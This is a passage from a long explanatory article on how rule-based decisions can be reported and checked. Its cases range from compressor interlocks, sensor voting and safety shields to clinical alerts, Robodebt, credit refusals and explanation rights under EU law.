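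The tasks also leave out much of what a rule report contains. In the insulin experiments, every fact had a value, so no condition was undecidable. The experiments therefore didn't test whether an operator would understand that "undecidable" calls for a repair, or would take it to mean that the gas level is probably fine. Participants also saw explanations only for single decisions and had no rule base to search, and nobody had to find a faulty rule, repair a sensor or contest a refusal. A rule report should be most useful for these tasks, but the results for following advice provide little evidence about them.

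In a better test for the compressor, experienced operators would receive the plant's manual and a series of restart decisions. Some decisions would be correct, some would use an outdated threshold, and some would rely on a sensor that was stuck or sending no readings. One group would see only the outcome, another the decisive condition, and a third the full table. The experimenters would record which faults each group found, how long it took, and how often people rejected correct decisions. The last measure is necessary because an operator who distrusted every report would catch all the errors but also reject every correct decision.

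## Use in plants, machines and vehicles

Safety engineers write their rules down before anything runs, because different people have to build the protective system from them and test it. At CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, Fernández, Blanco and colleagues describe this specification as the joint work of process, controls and safety experts, who need it to be simple, unambiguous and compact. The specification already contains the conditions, thresholds and actions, so a program only has to add the readings and results to explain a particular shutdown.

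### Interlocks and cause-and-effect tables

An interlock is a rule that prevents or forces an action when a condition holds. R2 and R3 are interlocks that prevent a restart. Other interlocks shut down a running machine, which engineers call a trip. Plants often set them out in a cause-and-effect table, with trip conditions in the rows and actions in the columns. For the running compressor, it might look like this:

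| Trip condition | Stop motor | Close gas inlet | Open vent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibration above 11 mm/s | X | | |
| Oil pressure below 1.0 bar | X | | |
| Detector A or B above 40% | X | X | X |

The motor stops if any condition marked in its column is met, so each column joins its conditions with "or". Fernández and colleagues describe these tables as a visual form of Boolean expressions and consider them suitable for stateless logic, which depends only on the current readings. A rule such as "wait ten minutes after a trip" requires a memory of past events, so engineers have to document it elsewhere.

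The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard *Cause and effect matrix* (2018) sets minimum requirements for cause and effect tables so that different engineering disciplines can exchange them. It doesn't cover turning a table into controller code. A programmer could therefore miss an X that links a cause to an effect, and an explanation copied from the table would then describe an action that the controller never took. The explanation should come from the controller's record, which an engineer can compare with the table.

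The word "cause" can also mislead, because in these tables it means a trip condition, not the physical cause of the problem. The IEC distinguishes these tables from fishbone diagrams, which people also call cause-and-effect diagrams and use to collect possible reasons for a fault.

### Voting among three sensors

If a trip depends on one sensor, a fault in that sensor can stop a healthy machine or leave a dangerous one running. Plants therefore often install three and trip the machine when at least two read high. With V1, V2 and V3 for the condition "vibration above 11 mm/s" at each sensor, the rule is

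trip = (V1 and V2) or (V1 and V3) or (V2 and V3).

Suppose the third sensor fails. Kleene's tables give these results:

| V1 | V2 | V3 | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| met | met | undecidable | met |
| not met | not met | undecidable | not met |
| met | not met | undecidable | undecidable |

When the two working sensors agree, the third could not have changed the result. When they disagree, the plant needs a fallback policy. The policy can count the failed sensor as a vote to trip, so that one high reading is enough, or as a vote against tripping, so that both working sensors must read high.

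Assume that each working sensor has a 1% chance of reading high on a healthy machine and a 1% chance of reading low on a dangerous one, and that these errors are independent. The choice then has the following effect:

| Situation | Needless trip of a healthy machine | Missed trip of a dangerous machine |
|---|---|---|
| All three sensors work | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| One has failed and counts as a vote to trip | 1.99% | 0.01% |
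| One has failed and counts as a vote against | 0.01% | 1.99% |

With three working sensors, an error requires at least two wrong readings, and the probability of that is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.0003. With one sensor out of service, the plant will have either more needless trips or more missed ones.

The report has to include the policy for counting failed sensors. Otherwise, an operator who sees a trip after one high reading out of three will probably conclude that the voting logic is broken. A better report would be "V1 high, V2 normal, V3 failed and counted as a vote to trip". The figures also assume that the sensors fail independently. If all three are on the same loose bracket, they may agree on a wrong reading, and the record of the vote will look normal.

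### Which condition came first

A trip soon makes other conditions true. If the compressor trips on vibration and its shaft drives the oil pump, oil pressure falls below 1.0 bar within seconds. By the time the operator looks at the screen, the conditions in two rows of the table are met. Neither is decisive any more, because either one alone would keep the motor off.

The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' glossary entry *first out* defines first-out indication as an alarm panel feature that shows which interlock caused a trip. The controller uses the order of events to identify the cause, storing the first condition separately from those that follow. In one sequence in Ronan Engineering's *Ronan X16PDM User Manual* (2002), later alarms only switch on a steady light, which goes out when the reading returns to normal. An investigator who arrives after that would need a stored log to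 find out about them.

First-out indication has limits. A controller that checks its inputs every 100 milliseconds can't determine the order of two events within the same interval, so it should report them as simultaneous. The first condition to trip may also not be the original problem. For example, a blocked oil filter could damage a bearing and cause a vibration trip before the pressure at the sensor fell far enough to cause a trip.

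A large upset can set off many more alarms than this. Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021) says a common problem is that operators get so many alarms at once that they don't know which to respond to first. It attributes this to poor prioritisation and to plants not using techniques such as state-based alarming, which changes the alarms to suit what the plant is doing. For instance, once the compressor has stopped, low oil pressure is normal and needs no alarm. InTech (2019), a magazine for automation engineers, mentions that such methods help after a compressor trip.

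A full evaluation record on the main screen would add to the alarm flood. It seems better to show the operator the first-out condition and anything that still needs action, and keep the rest for the investigation. The record should include suppressed alarms and the rule that suppressed them, or an investigator may think the conditions behind them never occurred.

### Generating the tables from a knowledge graph

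Engineers usually compile cause-and-effect tables by hand from drawings and operating notes. Vyas, Gill and Mercangöz (2026), in *Automating Cause–Effect Specification with Knowledge Graphs and Large Language Models*, generate these tables from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between named things. Their example is a small plant that mixes and bottles liquids. The graph links each piece of equipment to its possible faults, and each fault to its symptoms, causes and safety actions. A query follows these links and writes a row for each combination it finds.

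The language model GPT-4o-mini then turns each row into a short text for operators and a rule that a program can check. Its instructions forbid it to invent thresholds or equipment. The query produced 15 rows covering 8 faults and 6 actions. Every rule had valid syntax and referred only to things in the graph, and an automatic check found no contradictory commands to the same piece of equipment.

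These checks test consistency. If someone had linked a pump fault to the wrong valve, the table, the text and the rule would all have repeated the mistake, just as XPLAIN would have repeated a false causal fact about digitalis. The query also starts from the safety actions, so a fault without an action gets no row. All 8 faults had an action here, but in a larger plant an engineer would have to compare the table with the full list of faults to find any that were missing.

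Rules can also work against each other without sending contradictory commands to the same device. One rule might open a valve to lower the pressure in a tank while another starts a pump that raises it. A report on either rule alone would be correct but would not explain why the pressure keeps swinging. An engineer needs both rules and the pressure readings over time to find the cause.

The operator texts describe faults rather than readings. One describes a partly open inlet valve that makes a tank fill slowly. This fault is only suspected until somebody checks the valve.

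### From a fired rule to a repair

After a rule fires, maintenance staff have to decide what to inspect. The 118 building rules collected by De Silva and colleagues contain 485 separate conditions, about four per rule. Nearly half the rules are for air handling units, which heat, cool and circulate air. One rule for a computer-room air conditioner fires if the unit is running and the returning air is at most 3 °F warmer than the supplied air. Such a small difference suggests the air is taking up little heat in the room, but a technician who reads the rule still doesn't know which part to check.

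The engineers who wrote the rules also wrote down possible causes and troubleshooting steps. Coding a new rule took about 30 minutes, and testing and documenting it took much longer. De Silva and colleagues turned this material into 6,690 multiple-choice questions to test whether language models could suggest the right action. Each question describes the equipment, the conditions that were met and usually how long they lasted. The model must choose the most relevant action or, in about a quarter of the questions, the one that does not fit.

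Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 72.7% and 73.6%, averaged over the types of equipment, and the differences between them could easily be due to chance. Nine engineering practitioners who answered a small set of questions averaged 45.0%. The models were the strongest tested, but newer ones have since appeared. Variations on the test made it harder for Claude Opus 4.6:

| Version of the test | Result for Claude Opus 4.6 |
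|---|---|
| Standard questions | 73.6% correct |
| No description of the equipment | 64.8% correct |
| Ten possible answers instead of four | 59.8% correct |
| Comparisons reversed, with "None of the above" added | 20.7% chose "None of the above", 63.4% kept the old answer |

In the last version, De Silva and colleagues swapped "above" and "below" so that the rule no longer supported its action. They conclude that the models recognise familiar rules rather than evaluate the conditions. That is plausible, although some of the old answers may still have been sensible. A sensor that needs calibration can read too low as well as too high, so "calibrate the sensor" could fit both versions.

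A building operator can avoid most of this risk by having the rule engine check the conditions and using the model only to suggest what to inspect. The technician's report then contains results recorded by the engine, such as "return air 2 °F warmer than supply air for two hours: met", and suggestions from the model, such as "check the chilled-water valve", which may be wrong.

### Procedures in nuclear control rooms

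Nuclear operators follow written procedures step by step, especially in emergencies. A 2011 guide from the engineering association IEEE, number 1786, divides computerised versions of these procedures into three types. Type 1 displays the text on a screen, much as on paper. Type 2 adds live plant data and can evaluate the conditions in a step. Type 3 can also send commands to equipment. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission covers computer-based procedures in NUREG-0700, its guidelines for reviewing control-room interfaces.

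A hypothetical procedure includes the step "Check that coolant pressure is above 120 bar. If not, go to step 14." Of the four pressure sensors, two read 131 and 129 bar, a third reads 0, and the system has marked the fourth as invalid. A program that averaged the three remaining values would get about 87 bar and send the crew to step 14, although the pressure is probably fine.

A more careful program might require at least two valid readings that agree within 5 bar. It would then report the condition as met, based on the readings of 131 and 129, and list one of the other two sensors as disagreeing and the other as invalid. If only one valid reading remained, the condition would be undecidable, and the program would prompt the crew to read another instrument. The record should show that a person entered that value, and when.

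The time matters because a condition can change after the crew has moved on. Pressure may be above 120 bar at step 6 and below it by step 9. If the procedure requires the crew to monitor the pressure, the program must keep checking it and alert them when it drops below 120 bar. Otherwise, a green tick beside step 6 would suggest that the pressure is still above that level.

### Monitors for traffic rules and operating limits

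An automated car can carry a monitor, a program that checks traffic rules continuously while the car moves. One simple version of the safe-distance rule asks whether both cars could brake to a standstill without colliding. If the following car drives at speed v and the car ahead at a lower speed u, both brake at rate b, and the following car reacts after t seconds, the required gap is

gap = v × t + (v² − u²) / (2b).

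For a car travelling at 30 m/s behind one at 20 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 5 m/s², the required gap is 15 + 50 = 65 metres. If the actual gap is 60 metres, the monitor can report both figures and mark the condition as not met. On a wet road where the cars could only brake at 4 m/s², the required gap would be 77.5 metres. The report should therefore include the braking rate, which is assumed and not measured by a sensor.

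Some traffic rules also depend on what happens next. Suppose the car has three seconds to restore the gap after another driver cuts in. After one second the gap is still too small, but the car hasn't broken the rule and may still comply. Even though every sensor works, the condition is undecidable until the car restores the gap or the time runs out. If the law only demands an "adequate" distance, the three-second limit is the engineers' choice.

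Robots have similar limits, such as a maximum speed when a person is nearby. Learned controllers have made such limits more important for explanation, because a neural network that moves a robot arm has no documented rule for each movement. In *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026) rated 324 general-purpose robot models against 149 criteria for industrial use, using a language model for much of the rating. Even the best met only a fraction of the criteria. Kube and colleagues recommend building the models into larger systems that people can audit.

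### Explaining a safety shield

A shield is a filter that removes actions it rates as too risky before a learned controller chooses among the rest. Shields are usually large lookup tables, and their entries don't show why an action was removed. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses decision trees to explain shields.

The shield needs a model of how the world responds to each action. For a state s, an action a and the next h steps, the risk is

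risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × risk(s′, h − 1),

where s′ is a possible next state and risk(s′, h − 1) is the chance of a safety violation from there if the controller takes the safest actions. Suppose an action leads to a state with a risk of 1% nine times out of ten, and otherwise to a state with a risk of 50%. Its risk is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 5.9%. The shield blocks it if the user has set the limit at 5%.

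Rieder and colleagues then sort states into four categories. In a safe state every action is within the limit, and in a critical state only some are. In a dangerous state none are, and in an unsafe state the violation has already happened. The user can ask for three levels of explanation. In their example, a vehicle is 4 metres from an obstacle and the user wants to know why it may not keep its speed:

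| Level | Question | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | How risky is the situation? | Critical, because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres |
| 2 | Which actions are allowed? | Only braking, because the distance is less than 5 metres |
| 3 | What would happen at the same speed? | The distance would fall to 2 metres, and even braking would then end in a collision within two steps |

The conditions in the first two levels are the tests on a path through a decision tree. Although nobody wrote the 5-metre threshold by hand, it describes a filter that blocks actions, unlike a rule inferred from a controller's behaviour. A program can check that the tree and the shield agree, because the number of states is finite. The third level shows the accident that the shield is meant to prevent, which a threshold can't show.

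In a dangerous state, where every action exceeds the risk limit, the shield allows the least risky one, which might still have a 30% chance of ending in a collision. Calling that action "allowed" would be accurate, but a reader could easily take it to mean "safe". The explanation should state that every action exceeded the limit and that the shield used its fallback policy.

These explanations cover only the shield. If the shield allows both braking and steering, they don't show why the controller steered instead of braking. They also depend on the world model. If the real brakes are weaker than the modelled ones, an explanation may describe the vehicle's speed as acceptable at 6 metres when the vehicle is in danger.

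### Agents that change engineering designs

AI agents now use engineering software to change designs that factories later build from. In *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose a system for checking these changes before they enter the official version. The system separately records the result of each rule, how complete the check was, and the final decision.

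Each rule is satisfied, violated or unknown. Let V be the set of violations and U the set of required facts that are unknown. The system then evaluates closure, meaning whether the mandatory checks were all there and the other conditions for approval hold. Closure is true, false or unknown, and it can add violations V_c or unknowns U_c. The decision uses the combined sets

V* = V ∪ V_c and U* = U ∪ U_c.

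If V* contains anything, the decision is negative. If V* is empty but U* is not, the decision is unresolved. The system approves a change only if both are empty and closure is true.

Closure catches a mistake that results for individual rules can't reveal. Suppose somebody loads the compressor's rule base without R3. The oil and vibration checks find nothing wrong, and no result is unknown, because no rule tests for gas. An engine that permits a restart whenever it finds no violation would start the machine with a dead gas detector. If the plant's list of mandatory checks includes gas, however, closure is unknown. The missing check then goes into U*, so the decision is unresolved and the system does not permit the restart. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that closure can't prove the list itself is complete.

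The design also distinguishes having enough evidence from passing the test. In one simulation of a cooling plate with a limit of 40 °C, reduced flow raised the temperature to almost 75 °C, so the plate failed even though the evidence was complete. A report containing only the word "complete" might have suggested that it passed.

The researchers tested prototypes of parts of the design. In 29 prepared hazardous cases, a system that trusted each tool's report of success accepted all 29 changes. Adding version checks and similar safeguards reduced the number accepted to 22, and adding the engineering rules reduced it to 0. The researchers had written the cases and the rules to the same specification, and they warn against reading the result as a probability of safety.

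Another test measured how often missing data delayed sound changes. When each of four required facts had a 20% chance of being temporarily missing, the system held back 55.5% of sound changes, close to the 59% chance (1 − 0.8⁴) that at least one fact would be missing. All the held changes went through once the data returned. A version that counted unknown facts as passed let hazardous changes through in 48 of 200 runs.

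The most instructive result was a failure with real design software. An agent based on the language model Qwen3.6-35B produced 18 designs for a metal bracket that were accepted even though the software had recorded, for all 18, that the mounting holes no longer matched the requirements. In one design, the centre of a hole was at 120.5 mm on a plate about 120 mm long. The mismatches never reached the rules because the code that passed on the software's output always reported "match". A separate audit script, which had its own error, passed 17 of the 18.

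An evaluation record would have listed the mounting condition as met, which accurately reflected the engine's input but was wrong about the bracket. When Wang and colleagues corrected the code and reran the 18 records, the rules rejected all of them. To reveal such a fault, an explanation has to include the original measurement and its source, so that a reader can see that a hole marked "match" lies beyond the edge of the plate.

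### When a reasoning model makes the decision

Interlocks can only respond to conditions that somebody anticipated. If a pipe cracks where no sensor would detect it, every condition in the report may be "not met" while the plant leaks. Chemical plants leave many abnormal situations to operators, who have to work out what is wrong from incomplete and sometimes conflicting readings.

In *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, Alhazmi (2026) used a language model to manage abnormal situations in the Tennessee Eastman process, a widely used simulation of a chemical plant. The model could change nine settings within fixed ranges, switch on two ready-made protective components, start one of four approved procedures, do nothing, or shut the plant down. It could not move valves directly. A program checked each proposal against fixed limits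 and, for changes to settings or components, simulated the next six hours.

Alhazmi ran each of 13 scenarios three times with different measurement noise. The basic control system kept the plant within its hard limits in 24 of the 39 runs. With Claude Sonnet 5 at high reasoning effort, the plant stayed within them in all 39, and did so again without the checks.

This is strong evidence that a reasoning model can do the task in simulation, but a fixed rule table with the same options did it equally well. However, the model identified the underlying fault in all 15 runs that the basic controls had failed to handle, while the rule table identified it in only 2. This comparison somewhat favours the model, because the rule table was written to respond to alarms, not to diagnose faults, and a run counted as correct if any of the model's successive diagnoses was right.

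The model's advantage is therefore in diagnosis, which is also the part that a rule report can't verify. In one run, the model responded to a reactor-pressure alarm by switching on a component that corrects the mix of reactants. An explanation could draw on these sources:

| Question | Answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the system call the model? | Reactor-pressure alarm at 2.9 hours | Recorded rule |
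| Why did it accept the action? | The action was on the approved list, and the simulation predicted no unacceptable risk | Recorded checks |
| Why did the model choose this action? | It diagnosed a disturbance in the reactants | The model's own statement |
| What was wrong with the plant? | The mix of reactants had changed | The settings of the simulation |

In a real plant, somebody would have to investigate to answer the last question. The third answer may be right about the plant without describing how the model reached its choice. The experiments with hints in multiple-choice questions showed this for other models.

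The recorded checks also explain little about why the plant stayed safe, since it did equally well without them. They explain even less about the failures. Across four model configurations, 3 of 156 runs ended in a trip. The program had accepted every action that led to those trips, so a report on each action would have listed all its checks as passed. In one of these runs, the model GLM-5.2 reacted to a disturbance that would have corrected itself, and its changes gradually drained a vessel until the low-level interlock stopped the plant.

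This was partly because the program simulated a normal plant, without the disturbance, and partly because it evaluated one action at a time. Alhazmi suggests checking how the plant develops over a series of actions. Engineers could write some of these checks as ordinary rules, such as "if the level has fallen since the last three changes, make no further change without an operator". The report could then show the pattern that led to the refusal.

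The benchmark contained no faults that lacked a protective component, so the 39 successes don't show how the model would handle one. Even if the runs were independent, 39 successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 7%. Alhazmi leaves the plant's interlocks in place beneath the model. If the model's decisions fail, a documented rule still stops the plant, and the first-out indication can identify which rule it was.

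## Use in decisions about patients, borrowers and claimants

When a rule stops a compressor, the operator mainly needs to know what to repair. Someone who is refused a loan or charged interest on a tax bill may also want to know whether the decision was lawful and how to challenge it. In medicine, the person reading the explanation is usually a professional who has to judge whether the rule suits the patient.

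US lenders must give rejected applicants specific reasons, and companies in the EU must explain certain automated decisions. In the US, medical software can avoid regulation as a medical device only if it meets several conditions, including giving clinicians an explanation they can review.

### Turning a guideline into an alert

Digoxin, a form of the digitalis that Swartout's program advised on, is more dangerous to patients with low potassium or magnesium. A guideline can simply tell doctors to check both levels before prescribing it. A computer also needs to know what counts as low, how recent the blood test must be, and when an alert would be pointless. A hospital might write a rule like this one, in which the figures are only illustrative:

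- Show an alert if the digoxin order is new, potassium is below 3.5 mmol/L or magnesium is below 0.7 mmol/L, and nobody has ordered treatment to correct the low level.
- Treat blood results more than 48 hours old as missing.

| Patient | Potassium | Magnesium | Correction ordered | Alert condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 0.8 | no | met |
| 2 | 3.1 | 0.8 | yes | not met |
| 3 | 3.1 | no result | no | met |
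| 4 | 4.1 | no result | no | undecidable |
| 5 | 4.1, three weeks old | 0.8 | no | undecidable |

The fourth patient needs a magnesium test, and the fifth needs a new potassium test. If the program treated missing results as normal, neither doctor would see a warning.

The second patient has the same blood results as the first, but an exclusion prevents the alert. Exclusions spare doctors warnings about problems they are already treating. But this one checks only whether someone has ordered the treatment, and the patient may not have received it yet. The record should therefore still show the low potassium and the exclusion.

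### What a clinician has to be able to review

In 2016, the US Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. *Clinical Decision Support Software*, non-binding guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration issued on 29 January 2026, explains the four criteria such software must meet. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information, and it must support a health professional's judgement without replacing it. Fourth, the professional must be able to independently review the basis for a recommendation and not have to rely primarily on the software.

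One of the FDA's examples of software that can qualify is a program that warns of low potassium or magnesium after a digoxin prescription. The FDA leaves the reference ranges to the laboratory or the clinician, so an explanation has to include the local ranges.

A rule report supplies much of what FDA recommends for the fourth criterion. In one example, software that lists treatment options for kidney failure also describes how the patient's data match the criteria in the practice guidelines and shows whether any expected data were missing. FDA also recommends putting the information most relevant to the decision first and making further detail available, much like a rule report that starts with the decisive conditions.

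In addition to rows such as "Potassium 3.1, below 3.5: met", the clinician needs a plain-language account of how the developers built and validated the software, including whether their data represent patients like the one being treated.

Even an excellent report can't satisfy the fourth criterion if the decision is urgent. FDA reasons that a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis, and that people rely too much on automated suggestions when they have to act quickly. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Covington, notes that FDA has still not defined "time-critical". In one of FDA's examples, software that predicts a patient's future cardiovascular risk can qualify for lighter regulatory treatment, but not if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

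Clinicians who can review a recommendation may still not notice when it is wrong, and the experiments on readers give little reason to assume that they will. FDA acknowledges that some developers may need to test whether their explanations are usable. The exclusion also covers only software for professionals. Software that makes recommendations to patients or caregivers remains a device, so under this exclusion patients depend on their clinician to pass on the reasons.

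### Plans that depend on missing facts

Alerts suit decisions with few options, but doctors treating complex lung cancer may have several reasonable options. Which ones are suitable can depend on a test result the doctors don't have. *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested MCE, a language-model system that writes treatment plans with prerequisites and fallbacks.

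One plan was for a 68-year-old who needed continuous oxygen and whose cancer seemed to have returned after surgery. Radiotherapy might control the tumour but also cause permanent lung damage. MCE ranked conservative local radiotherapy first. It also listed what doctors still had to establish, including whether the cancer had really returned, whether it had spread, and whether the lungs could tolerate treatment. The next step depended on the answers:

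| Result for a key prerequisite | Next step in the plan |
|---|---|
| Supported | Keep or advance local treatment |
| Refuted | Change to a less demanding option, such as palliative radiotherapy or supportive care |
| Unresolved | Keep the more conservative option, delay any escalation and reassess |

These correspond to met, not met and undecidable, and the plan includes a separate fallback for the undecidable case. However, a language model wrote the plan, and no rule engine checked the prerequisites.

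The study also includes 240 documented rules, but MCE never saw them. Twenty senior physicians wrote them as a marking key, with six rules for each of 40 cases. They classified 139 as acceptable and 101 as acceptable only under certain conditions, and recorded fallbacks and points on which experts could reasonably disagree. A plan's score was

score = 100 × Σ wᵢrᵢ / (2 × Σ wᵢ),

where rᵢ is 0, 1 or 2 depending on how well the plan satisfies rule i, and wᵢ is the rule's weight. The weight is 2 for rules on reassessment and governance and 3 for all others. Suppose five rules with weight 3 receive 2, 2, 2, 1 and 0, and one with weight 2 receives 1. The score is then 100 × 23 / 34, or about 68.

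In the main experiment, 250 physicians each wrote plans for nine cases, three with each type of support:

| Support | Average adjusted score |
|---|---|
| Case summary only | 53.40 |
| Case summary and retrieved reference material | 61.05 |
| Case summary and MCE's plan | 66.27 |

The reference material and MCE's plans came from the same knowledge base, so the 5.22-point difference between them (95% confidence interval 3.52 to 6.93) suggests that organising information into conditional plans helps. The largest gains were in treatment options and the conditions for choosing or changing them.

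The score is an imperfect measure of a plan's quality. It correlated fairly well with surgeons' judgements of whether a plan was acceptable (ρ = 0.671). But when the researchers deleted targeted content from 36 texts, the score fell for only 20 and rose for 15. Language models did the scoring in the main experiment, and all the cases had already been used in developing or evaluating MCE. The study did not measure whether patients did better.

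A plan can also mention the right prerequisites but connect them to the wrong actions. Three AI judges checked these connections in 40 complete plans, and at least one judge found a problem in 12 of them. Another test used 48 scenarios with changed conditions. Of the 48 plans, 13 met all six requirements, 12 had a clear gap, and 23 needed clinical review.

A hospital could reduce this risk by having physicians correct and approve the branches of a plan before new results arrive. A program could then check the results against the approved branches and record which branch applied. The physicians would still have to decide what counts as "able to tolerate treatment", which may be harder than setting a potassium limit.

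### Answering questions about a tax decision

Legislators have already written down many of the conditions for decisions about tax. The Dutch tax authority uses a tool called ALEF to build programs that apply these conditions. ALEF's rule language, Regelspraak, can be read by legal experts and run on a computer. Zuurmond, Borg and colleagues (2023) point out in *Human-centred explanation of rule-based decision-making systems in the legal domain* that tools like ALEF often lack good ways to explain decisions, and they add a question-based method for doing so.

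The method stores the rules in Neo4j, a graph database. A program imports ALEF's three models, which describe the people and things involved, the rules, and the input and output data. It then simplifies them into one graph in which variables connect the rules. To explain a decision, the program fills in the values from that case.

If a taxpayer asks why they owe interest, the program starts at the variable for the interest and follows links to the rule that set it, then to the variables in that rule's conditions. If another rule set one of those variables, the program can trace that rule too. MYCIN's HOW command similarly worked back from a conclusion to the rules that produced it.

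Zuurmond and colleagues distinguish ten types of question, five about a decision and five about the system. For tax interest, some of them might be:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| What | How much interest did the system charge, and from which data? |
| Why | Why do I have to pay interest? |
| Why not | Why did the system not set the interest at zero? |
| What if | What would I owe if I had paid a week earlier? |
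| How | How does the system calculate interest in general? |
| Whether | Does the system use every variable in its rules? |

Support staff use the graph on the taxpayer's behalf. They ask the question, then see the rule, a link to the law and the conditions that were met, such as an overdue payment. They explain this to the taxpayer. This helps people who would find a graph confusing, but the taxpayer may need a written copy of the dates and amounts to check them or show them to an adviser.

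The rule writers use the same graph to find faults. One check tests whether the available inputs can produce every output. If no rule sets the start date of the interest period, the program lists that variable as impossible to derive. Other checks detect unused variables and contradictory conditions. But a rule that didn't match the law, such as one with the wrong interest rate, could pass all these checks.

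### A correct report of an unlawful debt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how serious such a mismatch can be. From 2015 to 2019, the government used tax records to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. Entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records often covered a whole year. Where better information was missing, the scheme divided the annual income evenly between the fortnights and treated the result as the person's actual income in each.

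Suppose someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then lost their job and correctly claimed benefits for the second half. Their annual income was $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above $200 (a simplified figure), using the average produces an apparent overpayment of $400 for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. The person would be billed $5,200 that they don't owe.

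A report on this calculation could be entirely faithful:

| Condition | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fortnightly income above $200 | $1,000 | met |
| Benefit paid above the amount due | $400 too much | met |

The program applied these rules and did the arithmetic correctly, but it used an average income of $1,000 when the law required the actual income for that fortnight. If the report gave the source as "annual income of $26,000 divided by 26", the claimant could see the mistake immediately and send payslips. Without the source, they might think that an employer had reported the wrong wage.

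The government conceded in court in 2019 that a debt based on such averaging was unlawful, and later repaid more than A$700 million. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal. Good rule reports would have made individual debts easier to contest, but someone also needed to compare the scheme's rules with the law before the first bill was sent. Rule reports can help with that comparison only if someone who knows the law reads them and has the power to stop the system.

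### Reasons for refusing credit

When a US lender refuses an application, it must send the applicant an adverse-action notice. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the notice must give the specific reasons or tell the applicant that they can request them. It is not enough to state that the applicant failed to reach the required credit score or that the refusal followed internal policy.

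The loan example from Seneviratne and colleagues shows how much this matters. Alex's debts took up 40% of income, and the limit was about 35%. The lender could word the reason in several ways:

| Reason | Enough under Regulation B? | What Alex can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| "Your score was too low" | no | Very little |
| "Excessive obligations in relation to income" | yes | Look for errors in the records of debt and income |
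| "Your monthly debts of $2,000 are 40% of your income of $5,000. Our limit is 35%." | yes | Check each figure, or reduce monthly debts by $250 |

Under the official commentary on Regulation B, lenders can name a factor that counted against an applicant without explaining how or why it did. A rule-based explanation can easily include that information.

Beth is a harder case, because the rule itself tests a credit score. The report "credit score 605, below the minimum: not met" is faithful, but it doesn't meet the legal requirement. The lender also has to find the main reasons for the score. The commentary describes two ways to do this, both of which compare the applicant's points for each factor with an average. One uses the average for applicants at or just above the pass mark, and the other uses the average for all applicants. Suppose that Beth's points were as follows:

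| Factor | Beth | Average near the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 30 | 34 |
| Age of accounts | 12 | 20 | 30 |

Beth lost more points on payment history when compared with people near the pass mark (10 against 8), but more on the age of her accounts when compared with all applicants (18 against 14). Two lenders could therefore follow the commentary and still give different main reasons for the same score. However, if a documented rule refuses an application automatically, for example because of a recent bankruptcy, the commentary requires the lender to disclose that factor.

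### The procedure and principles actually applied

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment, even though her credit score was good. The credit-assessment company told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and argued that trade secrecy protected the rest.

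An expert appointed by the Austrian court listed the minimum CK would need. Most of it resembles an evaluation record:

| What the expert wanted disclosed | Counterpart in a rule report |
|---|---|
| The personal data used for each factor | The data for each condition |
| The mathematical formula | The rules and how they combine |
| The value CK received for each factor | The result of each condition |
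| The exact intervals in which different data receive the same value | The thresholds |

To let CK check this information, the expert also wanted a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same method in the six months before and after hers.

The CJEU focused on whether CK could understand and challenge the decision. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Disclosing an algorithm alone isn't enough. *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, a legal summary on Mondaq, adds that a complex formula or an account of every step wouldn't be concise and intelligible enough either.

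A short rule report could meet these requirements well if it gave the decisive condition, the data behind it and the change that would have altered the result. The words "actually applied" suggest that a company should be careful with rules inferred from a model's behaviour, since the model never applied them.

The CJEU ruled that a company that considers information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests of both sides. National law can't make it a general rule to refuse access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. The person affected might not see the whole rule behind the decision, but an independent body can check the rest.

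### The right to explanation in the AI Act

The GDPR right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing, whereas Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* can also apply when a person makes the decision using a system's output. Article 86 covers most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III. Systems for judging people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, according to *New application dates high risk AI system rules* from Leaseurope, a leasing industry association.

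Article 86 applies only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system must then explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". Article 86 does not specifically require formulas or thresholds, which the expert in CK's case did require.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but its practical effect is uncertain until the end of 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems in Annex III to 2 December 2027, including the rules that classify systems as high-risk, but it did not postpone Article 86. A borrower could argue that the right already exists because Annex III lists credit assessment, while a lender could reply that no system is legally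 high-risk yet.

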